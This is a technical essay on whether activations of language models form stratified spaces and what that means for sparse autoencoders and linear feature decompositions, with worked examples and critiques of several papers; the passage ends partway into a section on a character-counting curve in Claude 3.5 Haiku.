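# What stratified representation geometry implies for sparse autoencoders and linear feature decompositions

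## Activations, sparse autoencoders and stratified spaces

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small model trained on the internal vectors of a larger neural network. It rewrites each vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Each entry is a fixed direction, and researchers hope it corresponds to something a person can name, such as a city or a programming language. SAEs have had some success at scale. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) mentions their use in debugging deployed networks and in finding candidate biomarkers inside a model of epigenetic data.

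Other researchers describe the same kind of vectors geometrically, as lying in many pieces of different dimensions, some flat and some curved. Mathematicians call a set built this way a stratified space. Whether this account conflicts with the one behind SAEs depends on the exact claims in each.

### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a row of numbers from a table. This row is the token's input embedding, and it is the same wherever the token occurs. GPT2, an early OpenAI model, has 50,257 tokens and gives each one 768 numbers.

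Each layer of a transformer (the architecture behind nearly all current language models) then modifies the token's vector by adding an update computed from that vector and the vectors at other positions. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After a few layers, the vector for "bank" in a sentence about rivers differs from the vector for "bank" in a sentence about loans, although both started from the same row of the table. Here, an activation is the vector that a network holds at one layer for one token, or for one image patch in a vision model. SAEs for language models usually work on activations from the residual stream.

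### The linear representation hypothesis and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. According to the linear representation hypothesis, each feature has its own direction in activation space, and an activation is a weighted sum of the directions of the features present:

$$x = z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + \dots + z_n d_n,$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $z_i$ is its strength, and most of the strengths are zero. A linear map should then suffice to read off a feature's value, and adding a multiple of $d_i$ should suffice to change it. Bhalla and colleagues describe each concept, under this hypothesis, as a ray: one direction and a coefficient that stretches it. The hypothesis thus joins two claims that could come apart. One is that the contributions of different features add up. The other is that each contribution has a single dimension, and most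 of the geometric evidence against the hypothesis bears on this claim alone.

A network with 768 dimensions can have only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but it presumably represents many more features than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, the network uses more directions than it has dimensions, so the directions overlap somewhat.

For example, three features can be represented in two dimensions by the unit vectors $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (-0.5, 0.87)$ and $d_3 = (-0.5, -0.87)$, which are 120 degrees apart. The dot product of any two is −0.5. If only feature 1 is present, with strength 2, the activation is $(2, 0)$ and its dot products with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1. Setting the negative values to zero gives the correct strengths of 2, 0 and 0. If features 1 and 2 are both present with strength 1, the activation is $(0.5, 0.87)$ and the dot products are 0.5,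 0.5 and −1. The same procedure then identifies the correct features but halves their strengths. If all three features are present with strength 1, the activation is $(0, 0)$, and the features cannot be recovered from it.

Superposition therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that few features are present at once. It also gets much easier in high dimensions. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 1/64 in size, so a network can fit in far more than 4,096 directions with slight interference between them. Bhalla and colleagues extend the idea to features that each occupy several dimensions. In their account, superposition arises when the features' dimensions add up to more than the network has.

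### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE tries to run this sum backwards, from the activation to the strengths, without knowing the directions in advance. Its encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix of weights, usually adds a constant, and passes the result through a simple non-linear rule. This produces one coefficient for every dictionary entry. The coefficients are the latents, and the dictionary entries, which usually have length one, are the atoms. The decoder multiplies each atom by its latent and adds up the results (most implementations add a constant vector as well). Training adjusts the weights and the atoms together so as to minimise a loss, which in the notation of Bhalla and colleagues is

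$$\lVert x - zD \rVert^2 + \lambda R(z).$$

Here $x$ is the activation, $z$ is the list of latents, $D$ is the matrix whose rows are the atoms, and $zD$ is the reconstruction. The first term is the squared error. The second penalizes the use of many latents, with a weight $\lambda$ that the researcher sets. A hard limit on the number of active latents can replace this penalty.

The triangle of directions above shows why the second term is necessary. Since $d_1 + d_2 + d_3 = 0$, adding the same amount to all three latents doesn't change the reconstruction. The latents (2, 0, 0), (3, 1, 1) and (7, 5, 5) all reconstruct the activation $(2, 0)$ exactly, so the error term is zero for each. The second term is lower when fewer latents are active, so it selects (2, 0, 0), which matches how the activation arose.

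The number of non-zero latents for an activation is its L0. For (2, 0, 0) it is 1. Researchers often report an average over many tokens, so that an SAE "with an L0 of 50" uses about fifty atoms per token out of a dictionary of many thousands. Four rules for deciding which latents are non-zero recur in the literature:

- ReLU sets negative encoder outputs to zero and leaves positive ones as they are. Sparsity then has to come from the penalty, commonly the sum of the latents, which has the side effect of pushing the active latents below their proper size.
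- TopK keeps the *k* largest encoder outputs for each activation and sets the rest to zero. Every token gets the same budget of latents.
- BatchTopK pools the outputs for a whole batch of activations and keeps the largest ones overall, *k* per activation on average, so one token may use more latents than its neighbour. After training, a fixed threshold usually replaces the comparison within the batch.
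- JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold. An output above the threshold passes through unchanged and an output below it becomes zero, so here too L0 varies from token to token.

These rules all assume that a short sum of fixed directions describes an activation well, wherever it lies in the space, and none of them refers to the shape of the data.

### Manifolds and stratified spaces

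A manifold of dimension *n* is a space that, near every point, looks like a patch of ordinary *n*-dimensional space, up to bending and stretching. The full definition adds two technical conditions that exclude pathological cases. The surface of a ball is a manifold of dimension 2. The number *n* is called the intrinsic dimension, and it is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point within the manifold, however many dimensions the surrounding space has. A circle centred on the origin of a 4,096-dimensional activation space has intrinsic dimension 1, but the smallest flat subspace that contains it has dimension 2.

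The manifold hypothesis, in the classical form that *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) gives, is that high-dimensional observations concentrate near a smooth manifold of low intrinsic dimension. A connected manifold has one dimension throughout. A stratified space relaxes this. It is a union of smooth pieces, or strata, whose dimensions may differ, and it comes with a condition on how the pieces fit together. Writing $S_k$ for the piece of dimension $k$ and $\mathrm{cl}(S_k)$ for that piece together with its edge, Li and Sarwate (2025), in *Unraveling the Localized Latents*, state the condition as

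$$\mathrm{cl}(S_k) \setminus S_k \subset S_0 \cup S_1 \cup \dots \cup S_{k-1}.$$

In words, the edge of a piece must lie in pieces of lower dimension.

A horizontal plane with a vertical line running through it is a stratified space but not a manifold. Away from the crossing, each point on the plane has a small disc around it, and each point on the line has a short segment. The crossing point has neither. Removing a point from a disc leaves one connected piece, and removing an inner point from a segment leaves two, but removing the crossing point from its surroundings leaves three: a punctured disc, a segment above and a segment below. The strata are the crossing point, of dimension 0, the rest of the line, of dimension 1, and the rest of the plane, of dimension 2. The edge of the punctured plane is the crossing point, which has lower dimension, as the condition requires. If we kept the plane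 whole and removed the crossing point only from the line, the edge of the line would lie in the plane, which has higher dimension, and the condition would fail.

Local dimension, the number of independent ways in which the data vary near a given point, is 2 on the plane and 1 on the line. One can estimate it from a sample by counting the points within a distance *r* of a chosen point. On a piece of dimension *n*, the count grows like $r^n$, so a plot of the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of *r* has slope *n*. Suppose the line has 10 sample points per unit of length, the plane has 100 per unit of area, and the chosen point is on the line, one unit above the plane. There are 10 sample points within a distance of 0.5 and 20 within a distance of 1, so the count doubles when the radius doubles, and the slope is 1. Between distances of 2 and 4, the count rises from about 980 to about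 4,800, a factor of nearly five, because most of the points counted are now on the plane. The slope there is a little over 2. One can look for this change in slope in real data.

### A test on token embeddings

In *The structure of the token space for large language models*, Robinson, Dey and Sweet (2024) applied this count to the embedding tables of three open models. For GPT2, the median local dimension was about 16 for tokens containing a digit and 498 for all others. They saw clear bends in the curves and concluded, without a formal hypothesis test, that the embeddings form a stratified manifold.

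Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, supplied a statistical test and applied it to GPT2, Llemma7B, Mistral7B and Pythia6.9B. For each token, the null hypothesis is that the nearby embeddings come from a manifold without boundary and without sharp curvature. If so, the slope of the log-log curve should stay constant up to a certain radius. They reject the hypothesis for that token if the slope changes significantly at the 0.001 level.

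They also tested a weaker null hypothesis, that the surroundings form a fiber bundle. A narrow strip of paper illustrates the idea: at distances smaller than its width it looks two-dimensional, and at larger distances it looks like a line. The slope may fall in this way without contradicting the bundle hypothesis, but it may not rise. The preprint of the paper gives these counts for the manifold hypothesis, set here beside the number of false alarms that a 0.001 level would produce if every token were regular:

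| Model | Tokens | Rejections | False alarms expected without correction | Smallest p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2 | 50,257 | 68 | about 50 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Llemma7B | 32,016 | 33 | about 32 | 5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Mistral7B | 32,016 | 40 | about 32 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Pythia6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | about 50 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |

The fiber bundle hypothesis fails for 19 tokens in GPT2, three in Mistral7B, one in Llemma7B and none in Pythia6.9B.

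Robinson and colleagues call the rejections frequent, but they amount to between 1.0 and 1.4 tokens in a thousand, close to the rate expected by chance alone. The reported p-values are meant to include a correction for multiple testing. The counts stand if that correction covers the whole vocabulary, but most of the listed tokens could be false positives if it covers only the few slope changes examined at each token. A strict correction, which divides a 5 per cent level by the number of tokens in each model, would still leave seven tokens across the four models, including "clojure" in Llemma7B and "psychotic" in Pythia6.9B. One genuine irregularity is enough to refute the hypothesis for a whole table, since a manifold has to be regular everywhere. But this evidence does not show that singular points are common in token tables.

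Robinson and colleagues also argue that local dimension varies a great deal from token to token. In GPT2, at small radii, a quarter of the tokens have an estimated dimension of 20 or less and another quarter of 531 or more. This looks like better evidence for pieces of unequal dimension than the count of rejections, although the estimates are fragile. For Llemma7B, for example, the median is 4,096 at small radii, the full width of the space, and 11 at larger ones.

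### From token tables to activations

Rejecting the manifold hypothesis does not establish that a space is stratified. Robinson and colleagues state that their tests do not permit anyone to infer an alternative. A manifold that bends more sharply than the test assumes would also produce rejections, and they set the assumed limit by inspecting the curves of a random sample of tokens. Noise could also matter, because the bundle hypothesis fails if the embeddings scatter in more directions around some tokens than around others, even where the underlying signal is smooth. The test also does not check whether the edges of pieces lie in pieces of lower dimension, which is the condition that distinguishes a stratified space from a merely uneven one.

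The larger gap is that the test examines a finite table, with one point per token and no context, while SAEs learn from contextual activations, and every token of text run through the network supplies another. Robinson and colleagues argue that context does not generally remove irregularities in the table. By their theorem, a generic transformer preserves the topology of the space of token sequences in its output, provided that enough output tokens are collected and the context window is at least as long as that output. By their small-radius estimates of dimension, Mistral7B meets these conditions with 97 output tokens and Pythia6.9B with 217, while GPT2 and Llemma7B do not meet them. The theorem covers whole sequences and final outputs, so it does not give the local dimension of activations at a middle layer, where researchers often train SAEs.

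Direct measurements on contextual vectors are fewer, and they show something weaker than stratification. Vallisa, Ravenda and colleagues (2026), in *The Changing Geometry of Grammar*, estimated intrinsic dimension at each layer of four language models, including gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B. The dimension of closed-class words, such as prepositions and articles, rises at earlier layers than that of open-class words, such as nouns and verbs, and falls again sooner. Dimension therefore depends on the kind of token and on the layer, but a difference in averages between word classes is compatible with many shapes. Li and Sarwate fitted a mixture of sparse dictionaries to last-layer embeddings and found groups of differing dimension, but they had fixed the number of strata at five in advance. *Exploring the Stratified Space Structure of an RL Game* (2025) reports a stratified space in a transformer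 trained to play a game, where local dimension tends to spike before the player reaches a goal, but that network is not a language model. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* adopts a local or stratified picture of language embeddings as a working assumption.

Local dimension probably varies across activations, but a strict stratified structure is still a hypothesis. Even if the hypothesis is true, it may not contradict sparse linear features or be a problem for SAEs, because sums of a few directions at a time already fill a union of flat subspaces of different dimensions.

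## Sparse linear combinations already form a stratified space

Suppose that an SAE may use at most $k$ atoms for each activation. The set of atoms it uses is the support, $I$. With the support fixed and the coefficients free to take any value, the sums $\sum_{i \in I} z_i d_i$ fill a flat subspace through the origin, $V_I$, of dimension at most $k$. Another support gives another subspace, and every possible reconstruction lies in the union of them all:

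$$\Sigma_k = \bigcup_{|I| = k} V_I.$$

Sums of fewer than $k$ atoms belong to the union too, because a coefficient may be zero. If the decoder adds a constant vector, the set shifts but keeps its shape.

The idea comes from signal processing. Classical sampling theory, which studies how many measurements suffice to recover a signal, usually assumes that the possible signals form a single vector space. *Sampling Signals from a Union of Subspaces* (Lu and Do, 2008) assumes a union of subspaces instead. One example is a radar receiver that records $K$ echoes of a known pulse, with unknown delays and strengths. For fixed delays the possible recordings form a subspace, and each set of delays gives a different one. Another example is sums of $K$ atoms from a dictionary, with one subspace for each choice of atoms. *Sampling in a Union of Frame Generated Subspaces* (2009) credits Lu and Do with extending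 the theory from one subspace to many, though Lu and Do cite earlier work on special cases. A union is harder to work with mainly because it isn't closed under addition. Two sums of $k$ atoms each, with no atom in common, add up to a sum of $2k$ atoms, which usually lies outside $\Sigma_k$.

### Strata and unique supports

The number $2k$ also matters for whether a vector determines its support. If every set of $2k$ atoms is linearly independent, meaning that no atom in the set is a weighted sum of the others, then every vector in $\Sigma_k$ has exactly one sparse code and so one support. The reason is that if two different lists of latents, each with at most $k$ non-zero entries, gave the same vector, their difference would have at most $2k$ non-zero entries and give the zero vector, so the atoms at those entries would be linearly dependent. The condition is also necessary when coefficients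 may have either sign. If some set of $2k$ atoms is dependent, moving half of the terms to the other side of the equation gives one vector with two codes.

Under this condition, the number of active atoms sorts $\Sigma_k$ into strata. Let $S_j$ contain the vectors whose support has exactly $j$ atoms. Only one of the $j$-dimensional subspaces passes through a given point of $S_j$, since a second would give the point a second support. The others are finite in number and some distance away, so near that point $S_j$ is flat and has dimension $j$. A vector reaches the edge of its piece when one of its coefficients shrinks to zero, and there it has fewer than $j$ active atoms. Hence

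$$\mathrm{cl}(S_j) \setminus S_j = S_0 \cup S_1 \cup \dots \cup S_{j-1},$$

as the definition of a stratified space requires.

The condition fails, for example, when $k = 2$ and there are four atoms in three dimensions, any three of them linearly independent. The plane spanned by atoms 1 and 2 then meets the plane spanned by atoms 3 and 4 in a line that contains none of the four atoms. Every point on this line except the origin has two supports. The union is still a stratified space if we count the line as a separate stratum, but the number of active atoms no longer identifies the strata.

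Vectors with two sparse codes are exceptional. *Sampling Theorems for Signals from the Union of Finite-Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Blumensath and Davies, 2008) proves results that apply directly if we treat the dictionary as a linear map from sparse codes to activations. When the activation space has at least $2k$ dimensions, almost every dictionary gives every $k$-sparse code its own vector. When it has fewer than $2k$ but more than $k$, almost every dictionary still gives almost every $k$-sparse code its own vector. The paper also quotes an earlier theorem, which implies that in 4,096 dimensions, if every set of 4,096 atoms is linearly independent and a vector is a sum of 50 atoms, any other code for that vector uses at least 4,047 atoms.

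These results assume exact arithmetic. Two atoms with a dot product of 0.99 are linearly independent, but they are only about 8 degrees apart, and an error of 7 per cent of the vector's length is enough to make one look like the other. Lu and Do give a similar example in which three lines are projected onto a plane. The projected lines can be distinct but so close together that small errors confuse them. A trained dictionary with many near-duplicate atoms may therefore satisfy the condition and still give unstable supports.

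### Three atoms in three dimensions

Take three independent atoms in three-dimensional space, with $k = 2$. Together they are a basis, so every vector has a unique code $(z_1, z_2, z_3)$. At most two coefficients may be non-zero, so the union consists of the vectors with

$$z_1 z_2 z_3 = 0.$$

If the coefficients may have either sign, this is the union of three planes, one for each pair of atoms. Any two of the planes meet in the line through their shared atom, and all three meet at the origin. The strata are the origin (dimension 0), the three lines without the origin (dimension 1), and the three planes without the lines (dimension 2). Near a nonzero point on one of the lines, two planes cross. Removing the line leaves four separate sheets there, whereas removing a line from a disc leaves two, so the union is not a manifold.

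SAE latents are normally non-negative, so Bhalla and colleagues describe reconstructions as lying in a sparse non-negative cone. Each line then shrinks to a ray, and each plane to the wedge between two rays. The result is shaped like the corner of a room, where the floor and two walls are the wedges, the three edges are the rays, and the point where they meet is the origin. Only two wedges meet at each ray, so one could flatten the surface without tearing it. The surface is not smooth, but it is a manifold in the looser sense that ignores creases. With a fourth independent atom, three wedges would meet at each ray, and the union would not be a manifold even in that sense.

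Requiring non-negative coefficients can also restore uniqueness where the condition on $2k$ atoms fails. The three directions set 120 degrees apart in a plane are linearly dependent. Because $d_1 + d_2 = -d_3$, one vector has two signed codes, but only $d_1 + d_2$ has non-negative coefficients. The wedges between pairs of directions cover the plane and overlap only along the rays, so each vector has exactly one non-negative code with at most two active atoms.

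Planes that cross also disturb the count of nearby points, from which one estimates local dimension. Suppose that the three atoms are perpendicular and that sample points cover the planes evenly. Choose a point in one plane, at a small distance $h$ from one of the crossing lines and far from the other. Up to radius $h$, the count grows with the area of a disc, $\pi r^2$, and the slope of the log-log curve is 2. Beyond $h$, the sphere of radius $r$ also takes in a disc of the second plane, and the count grows like

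$$\pi r^2 + \pi (r^2 - h^2) = \pi(2r^2 - h^2).$$

The slope is now $4r^2/(2r^2 - h^2)$. It jumps from 2 to 4 at radius $h$, falls to about 2.3 at $2h$, and then approaches 2. For the non-negative wedges, it jumps from 2 to 3. Because the slope rises, a set of two-dimensional pieces made only of sparse linear sums would fail both of Robinson and colleagues' tests near its crossings.

### Counting supports in a realistic SAE

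There are $\binom{n}{k}$ possible supports with $k$ active atoms out of $n$. This is 3 in the small example and about $10^{146}$ for an SAE with 16,384 atoms, of which 50 are active. Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs with 32,768 atoms on 500 million tokens. With 64 active latents, such an SAE has about $10^{200}$ possible supports, so its training data could cover only a tiny fraction of them.

So many pieces can fit into a few thousand dimensions because they share atoms. Blumensath and Davies show that the dimension required for stable recovery, not just uniqueness, grows with the logarithm of the number of subspaces, and the natural logarithm of $10^{146}$ is only about 336.

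Sparse linear features therefore predict singular points. They are also compatible with varying local dimension. The full union $\Sigma_k$ has dimension $k$ near every point, because a vector with fewer active atoms always has vectors with $k$ active atoms next to it. But real data needn't fill the union, so its local dimension can vary. Suppose that one kind of token uses 20 atoms and another uses 200, and that active latents stay well above zero. If the atoms overlap little, a small enough neighbourhood of an activation contains only activations with the same support, so the local dimension is 20 for the first kind and 200 for the second. A JumpReLU threshold keeps active latents away from zero in the reconstructions.

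Neither finding alone refutes sparse linear features. However, a very high local dimension would be hard to reconcile with a sum of only a few atoms. The estimates for many GPT2 tokens are that high, but they are fragile.

### One subspace per point, or several parts at once

*Sparse Subspace Clustering* (Elhamifar and Vidal, 2012) also uses a union of subspaces, but for clustering. Each data point belongs to one of several subspaces, and neither the subspaces nor their dimensions are known. For example, images of one person's face under changing light lie close to a single low-dimensional subspace, and images of another person's face lie close to a different one. The task is to sort the images by person.

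Their algorithm uses the data as its own dictionary. A point in a subspace of dimension $m$ is a combination of $m$ other points from that subspace, provided that these are in general position. A combination that draws on other subspaces will typically need more points. The algorithm therefore looks for a short combination, by solving for each point $y_i$

$$\min \lVert c_i \rVert_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i = Y c_i, \; c_{ii} = 0.$$

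Here the columns of $Y$ are all the data points, $c_i$ lists the coefficients, and the last condition prevents a point from representing itself. The algorithm minimizes the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients instead of the number of non-zero coefficients, which is computationally hard to minimize in general. It then links two points when either uses the other, with weight $|c_{ij}| + |c_{ji}|$, and splits the resulting graph into clusters. Because it doesn't rely on nearness, it can handle points close to an intersection, where a point's nearest neighbours may come from both subspaces. Elhamifar and Vidal prove that the method finds the right combinations under conditions on the arrangement of the subspaces and the distribution of the data, and they extend it to noisy data.

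Bhalla and colleagues explain why this method does not carry over to activations as they model them. Subspace clustering gives each point $x_i$ a single label $\ell(i)$:

$$x_i = U_{\ell(i)} z_i + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $U_{\ell(i)}$ is a basis for that point's subspace and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise. In an additive mixture, an activation is a sum of points from several sets at once, such as one for a day of the week and another for the tone of the sentence. To represent that activation by other activations, the coefficients have to reach across every set that is active in it. Bhalla and colleagues therefore cluster atoms instead of activations.

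Each $k$-sparse sum above formally has a label, its support, but with $10^{146}$ possible supports this label is useless for clustering. Elhamifar and Vidal assume that each subspace contains more data points than it has dimensions, whereas in an SAE with 50 active latents most supports will occur once or never. Both models are unions of subspaces, and the substantive difference is whether the subspaces are built from a shared set of atoms.

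### Observations that could separate the two pictures

Flat pieces, crossings and unequal dimensions are consistent with both a set of sparse linear sums and a more general stratified space. The two can differ in four respects, each of which suggests a test.

- Curvature inside a piece. Activations with the same support should lie in a flat subspace and, if the latents vary freely, should spread out within it. A circle in the plane of two atoms does lie in such a subspace, but its latents obey $z_1^2 + z_2^2 = 1$. Curvature of this kind counts against independent one-dimensional features and leaves the sum itself intact. Noise hides it over short distances: on a circle of radius 1, with noise of size 0.05, the curve's departure from a straight line is smaller than the noise up to about 18 degrees from the point of contact. A longer arc shows the bend, but it takes samples spread along the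 arc.
- Pieces that do not share atoms. When supports are unique, two subspaces $V_I$ and $V_J$ meet exactly in the span of their common atoms. Two unrelated 50-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space generically meet only at the origin. Shared directions are thus evidence for a common dictionary. Subspaces estimated from finite samples almost never meet exactly, however, so a researcher must decide how small an angle counts as a meeting. A mean vector common to all activations can also produce a shared direction that has nothing to do with features.
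- Missing sub-supports. If three atoms can be active together and independently, each pair and each single atom should occur as well. Blumensath and Davies consider tree-structured supports, in which some of these combinations are excluded. An atom for poodles might be active only when an atom for dogs is. Eldar and Mishali (2009), in *Robust Recovery of Signals From a Structured Union of Subspaces*, treat signals that lie in a sum of several subspaces, so that whole groups of atoms enter together. Both models remain linear, so missing combinations count only against independent features. Rare combinations are also easy to miss. One that makes up one in 10,000 of the relevant tokens is absent from a random sample of 10,000 more than a third of the time, and noise around an activation threshold can create or delete combinations.
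- A smooth part where a corner is predicted. In the example of the room, a path that gives up atom 2 and takes up atom 3 runs along the floor to an edge and then up the wall, with a right-angled turn. A smooth curved feature would turn gradually at the point where one atom hands over to the next. Noise rounds off the corner at its own scale, and a smooth bend tighter than that scale looks like a corner. Sparse sampling near the edge has the same effect.

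All four tests need a way to group activations. If a trained SAE supplies the groups, its assumption of fixed directions influences the result. Known labels, such as days of the week, avoid this problem but restrict the tests to concepts someone has already thought of.

### A rank test on SAE codes

*Sparsification and Reconstruction from the Perspective of Representation Geometry* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the codes of SAEs trained on language models lie on stratified manifolds. The researchers tested pre-trained SAEs for GPT2-Small, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B on short prompts about nine concepts, such as "Monday in workweek." They added random noise of increasring strength to the activations, encoded the results and arranged the latents in a three-way table of prompts, token positions and latents, keeping at most 2,048 latents. They then unfolded the table along each of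 its three dimensions to get three matrices $F$. For each matrix, they computed $FF^{\top}$, added a tiny constant to the diagonal and calculated a measure of its rank.

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions among its columns. Sun and colleagues found that the rank for the latents, $r_3$, changed with the noise. For weekdays in GPT2-Small, it rose from 88 without noise to 183 at the highest noise levels. They take this change as proof that the SAE's representation is stratified.

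The strata in this argument are sets of matrices. The symmetric matrices of a given size with no negative eigenvalues form a stratified space, in which each stratum contains the matrices of one rank. *Latent Space Characterization of Autoencoder Variants* (Shrivastava, Rameshan and Agnihotri, 2024), from which Sun and colleagues take the method, describes this as well known. It is true whatever the data look like. For each unfolding, an entire collection of prompts yields one such matrix, which is a single point in this space. A change of rank means that the point has moved to another stratum, but it does not imply that the latents behind the matrix lie in pieces of different dimension.

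Two examples show that the inference fails in both directions. Points on a line through the origin form a matrix of rank 1, and a little noise in a second direction raises the rank to 2, even though the line is smooth and one-dimensional everywhere. Points on two crossing lines in a plane form a matrix of rank 2 with or without noise in that plane, even though the crossing is singular.

The way Sun and colleagues measure rank also produces an artefact. They discard singular values that are almost zero, set a threshold at the first quartile of the rest, and count the values above it, so the count is always about three quarters of the values that remain. Along the prompt side, their 60 prompts about months give a rank of 45, the 35 about weekdays give 26, and the 72 about chemical elements give 54, in every model and at every noise level. The quartile rule is enough to explain these ranks,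 though Sun and colleagues suggest that information-dense, consistent prompts may stabilize them. The rule also caps $r_3$. The 35 weekday prompts have seven token positions each, which makes 245 positions, and the rank stops rising at 183, which is three quarters of 245 rounded down.

There is still a real increase in the number of independent codes as noise grows, and sparsity explains much of it. Sun and colleagues say in their appendix that noise may activate more latents and so add directions. Repeated text probably contributes too. Seven of the weekday prompts begin with "Day", and a left-to-right model gives that first token the same activation each time. The seven identical codes contribute only one direction, but separate noise on each can make them contribute seven. Codes with at most $k$ non-zero latents also lie in a union of coordinate subspaces for any input, including random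 vectors, so we would learn nothing about the language model from finding strata in them.

In a second experiment in the same paper, Sun and colleagues examined the points themselves. They compressed activations and codes to 50 dimensions with UMAP, a non-linear method that tries to preserve neighbourhoods, and then clustered them. The average dimension within clusters was between 2.6 and 3.8 for the activations, and slightly higher for the codes in eight of the nine combinations of model and concept. The codes also had more connected components per cluster in seven of the nine, and the researchers concluded that encoding splits clusters into more substructures. But the number of components in each cluster is close to the number of points. For weekdays in GPT2-Small, 245 positions in nine clusters make about 27 points per cluster, with a reported average of about 26 components. Nearly every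 point seems to count as its own component, so a rise in this number mostly means larger clusters. With so few points per cluster, small differences in dimension are also weak evidence of separate strata.

The rank test would be more informative with controls: inputs drawn from a known smooth curve, a dense code of the same data, and SAEs trained at several levels of sparsity. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for regularization, which sets the sparsity during training. To learn about the network itself, researchers would have to measure the neighbourhoods of individual activations before an SAE encodes them.

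## Features with several dimensions and curved shapes

Curvature inside a piece would count against independent one-dimensional features. Researchers have looked for such curvature mostly in concepts whose shape they can guess in advance, such as weekdays, dates and numbers. Two one-dimensional features that vary independently also fill a plane, so finding a feature that fills a plane is not enough to rule them out.

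### Irreducible features

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, proposed a criterion that separates the two cases. They define a feature of dimension $d_f$ as a function that assigns $d_f$ numbers to every input in some set. Over many inputs, these numbers form a cloud of points. The feature is reducible if, after some rotation and shift, its coordinates split into two groups $a$ and $b$ that meet at least one of two conditions:

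- The groups are statistically independent, so that $p(a, b) = p(a)\,p(b)$. The latitude and longitude of places might be an example.
- The cloud is a mixture of two parts that don't overlap, and $b$ is always zero in one of them. An example is the breed of a dog, with one axis per breed.

A feature is irreducible if it meets neither condition under any rotation and shift. One can still write it as a sum of one-dimensional coordinates, but those coordinates depend on each other.

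Real clouds rarely meet either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two scores for features in a plane. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two coordinates over all rotations, which is zero if some rotation makes them independent. The mixture index is the largest share of points that lie close to any one line, where "close" means within a tenth of the points' root-mean-square distance from that line.

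A Gaussian cloud has a mixture index of about 8 per cent, but its separability index is zero, so it is reducible. If half the points lie on each of two perpendicular lines, the mixture index is at least 50 per cent. For points spread evenly around a circle, the band that holds the most points lies just inside the edge and contains about 22 per cent of them. The mutual information between the circle's two coordinates is infinite, since one coordinate determines the other up to its sign. Of the three shapes, only the circle looks irreducible on both indices.

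The seven weekdays are a less clear case than a full circle. If they sit exactly at the corners of a heptagon, a line through two corners contains two sevenths of the points, which satisfies the formula that Engels and colleagues give for a mixture. Their verbal explanation is stricter and requires that the two parts never be active together. All seven points would then have to lie on two perpendicular lines, which can hold at most four of them. It therefore matters whether activations fall between the corners. Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very late on Monday" and projected the layer 30 activations onto the weekday plane. Activations for early times moved towards the previous day, and those for late times moved towards the next.

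### Interventions on the weekday circle

Engels and colleagues looked for multidimensional features by grouping SAE atoms that point in similar directions, rebuilding activations from one group at a time and scoring the resulting clouds of points. Among 1,000 groups for GPT2-Small, the group for weekdays ranked 9th, the one for years of the twentieth century 15th and the one for months 28th. They could not explain why they found so few other interpretable examples.

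They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday prompts and 125 of 144 month prompts correctly. Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143 correctly. They fitted a plane in which each starting day sits at its own angle on a circle. At the token for the day, they moved the activation to another day's position in the plane and set its components outside the plane to their average over the prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. Tests of positions inside and outside the circle in Mistral 7B suggested that the model uses the angle to identify the day.

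For these prompts, a plane contains most of the information about the day that the models need. But a circle can also be present in a model that cannot do the arithmetic. GPT2 has the circles, yet it answered only 8 of the weekday prompts and 10 of the month prompts correctly, where guessing would yield about 7 and 12.

### Distance along a curve

A plot of two principal components leaves out part of the shape. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) observed that the weekday and month loops in Mistral 7B also bend up and down when plotted in three dimensions. They asked how distance on such a curve relates to similarity of meaning.

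Suppose that the network represents a value $z$ by a unit vector $\phi(z)$, and that the cosine similarity of nearby values is a smooth decreasing function $g$ of the squared distance $d^2$ between them. Since $g(0) = 1$, a short step satisfies

$$\lVert \phi(z) - \phi(z') \rVert^2 = 2 - 2g(d^2) \approx -2g'(0)\,d^2.$$

Short steps on the curve are therefore proportional to short steps in the concept. Adding up these steps shows that any path on the curve is $\sqrt{-2g'(0)}$ times as long as the corresponding path in the concept. The straight-line distance between far-apart values need not be proportional to their distance in the concept, because the curve may bend back towards itself.

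Modell and colleagues tested this on OpenAI text embeddings of colours and dates, and on SAE-filtered GPT2-Small activations for years of the twentieth century. The years lie along their curve in almost perfect order, with a rank correlation above 0.99. Distances along the curve have a correlation of 0.99 with distances on a scale of $\log(2019 - \text{year})$, a much better fit than the number of years between them. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is about six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. Dates fit a plain yearly cycle, with a correlation of 0.97, and colours fit a wheel of hues only weakly.

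Modell and colleagues chose the logarithmic scale, which uses 2019 as the year of GPT2's release, after the simple one had failed, so the fit needs to be tested on other models. To get a match for colours and dates, they also had to discard all but a few principal components, and the discarded components often had clear structure. Distance along these curves may well reflect meaning, but perhaps a richer meaning than any scale chosen beforehand can capture.

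### A curve for counting characters

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studied a curve that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to predict line breaks in text with a fixed line width, a task it does well. To do this, the model has to track how many characters the current line already contains, although it receives only tokens. The researchers removed the line breaks from prose, inserted new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and averaged the layer 2 activations for each character count from 1 to 150.

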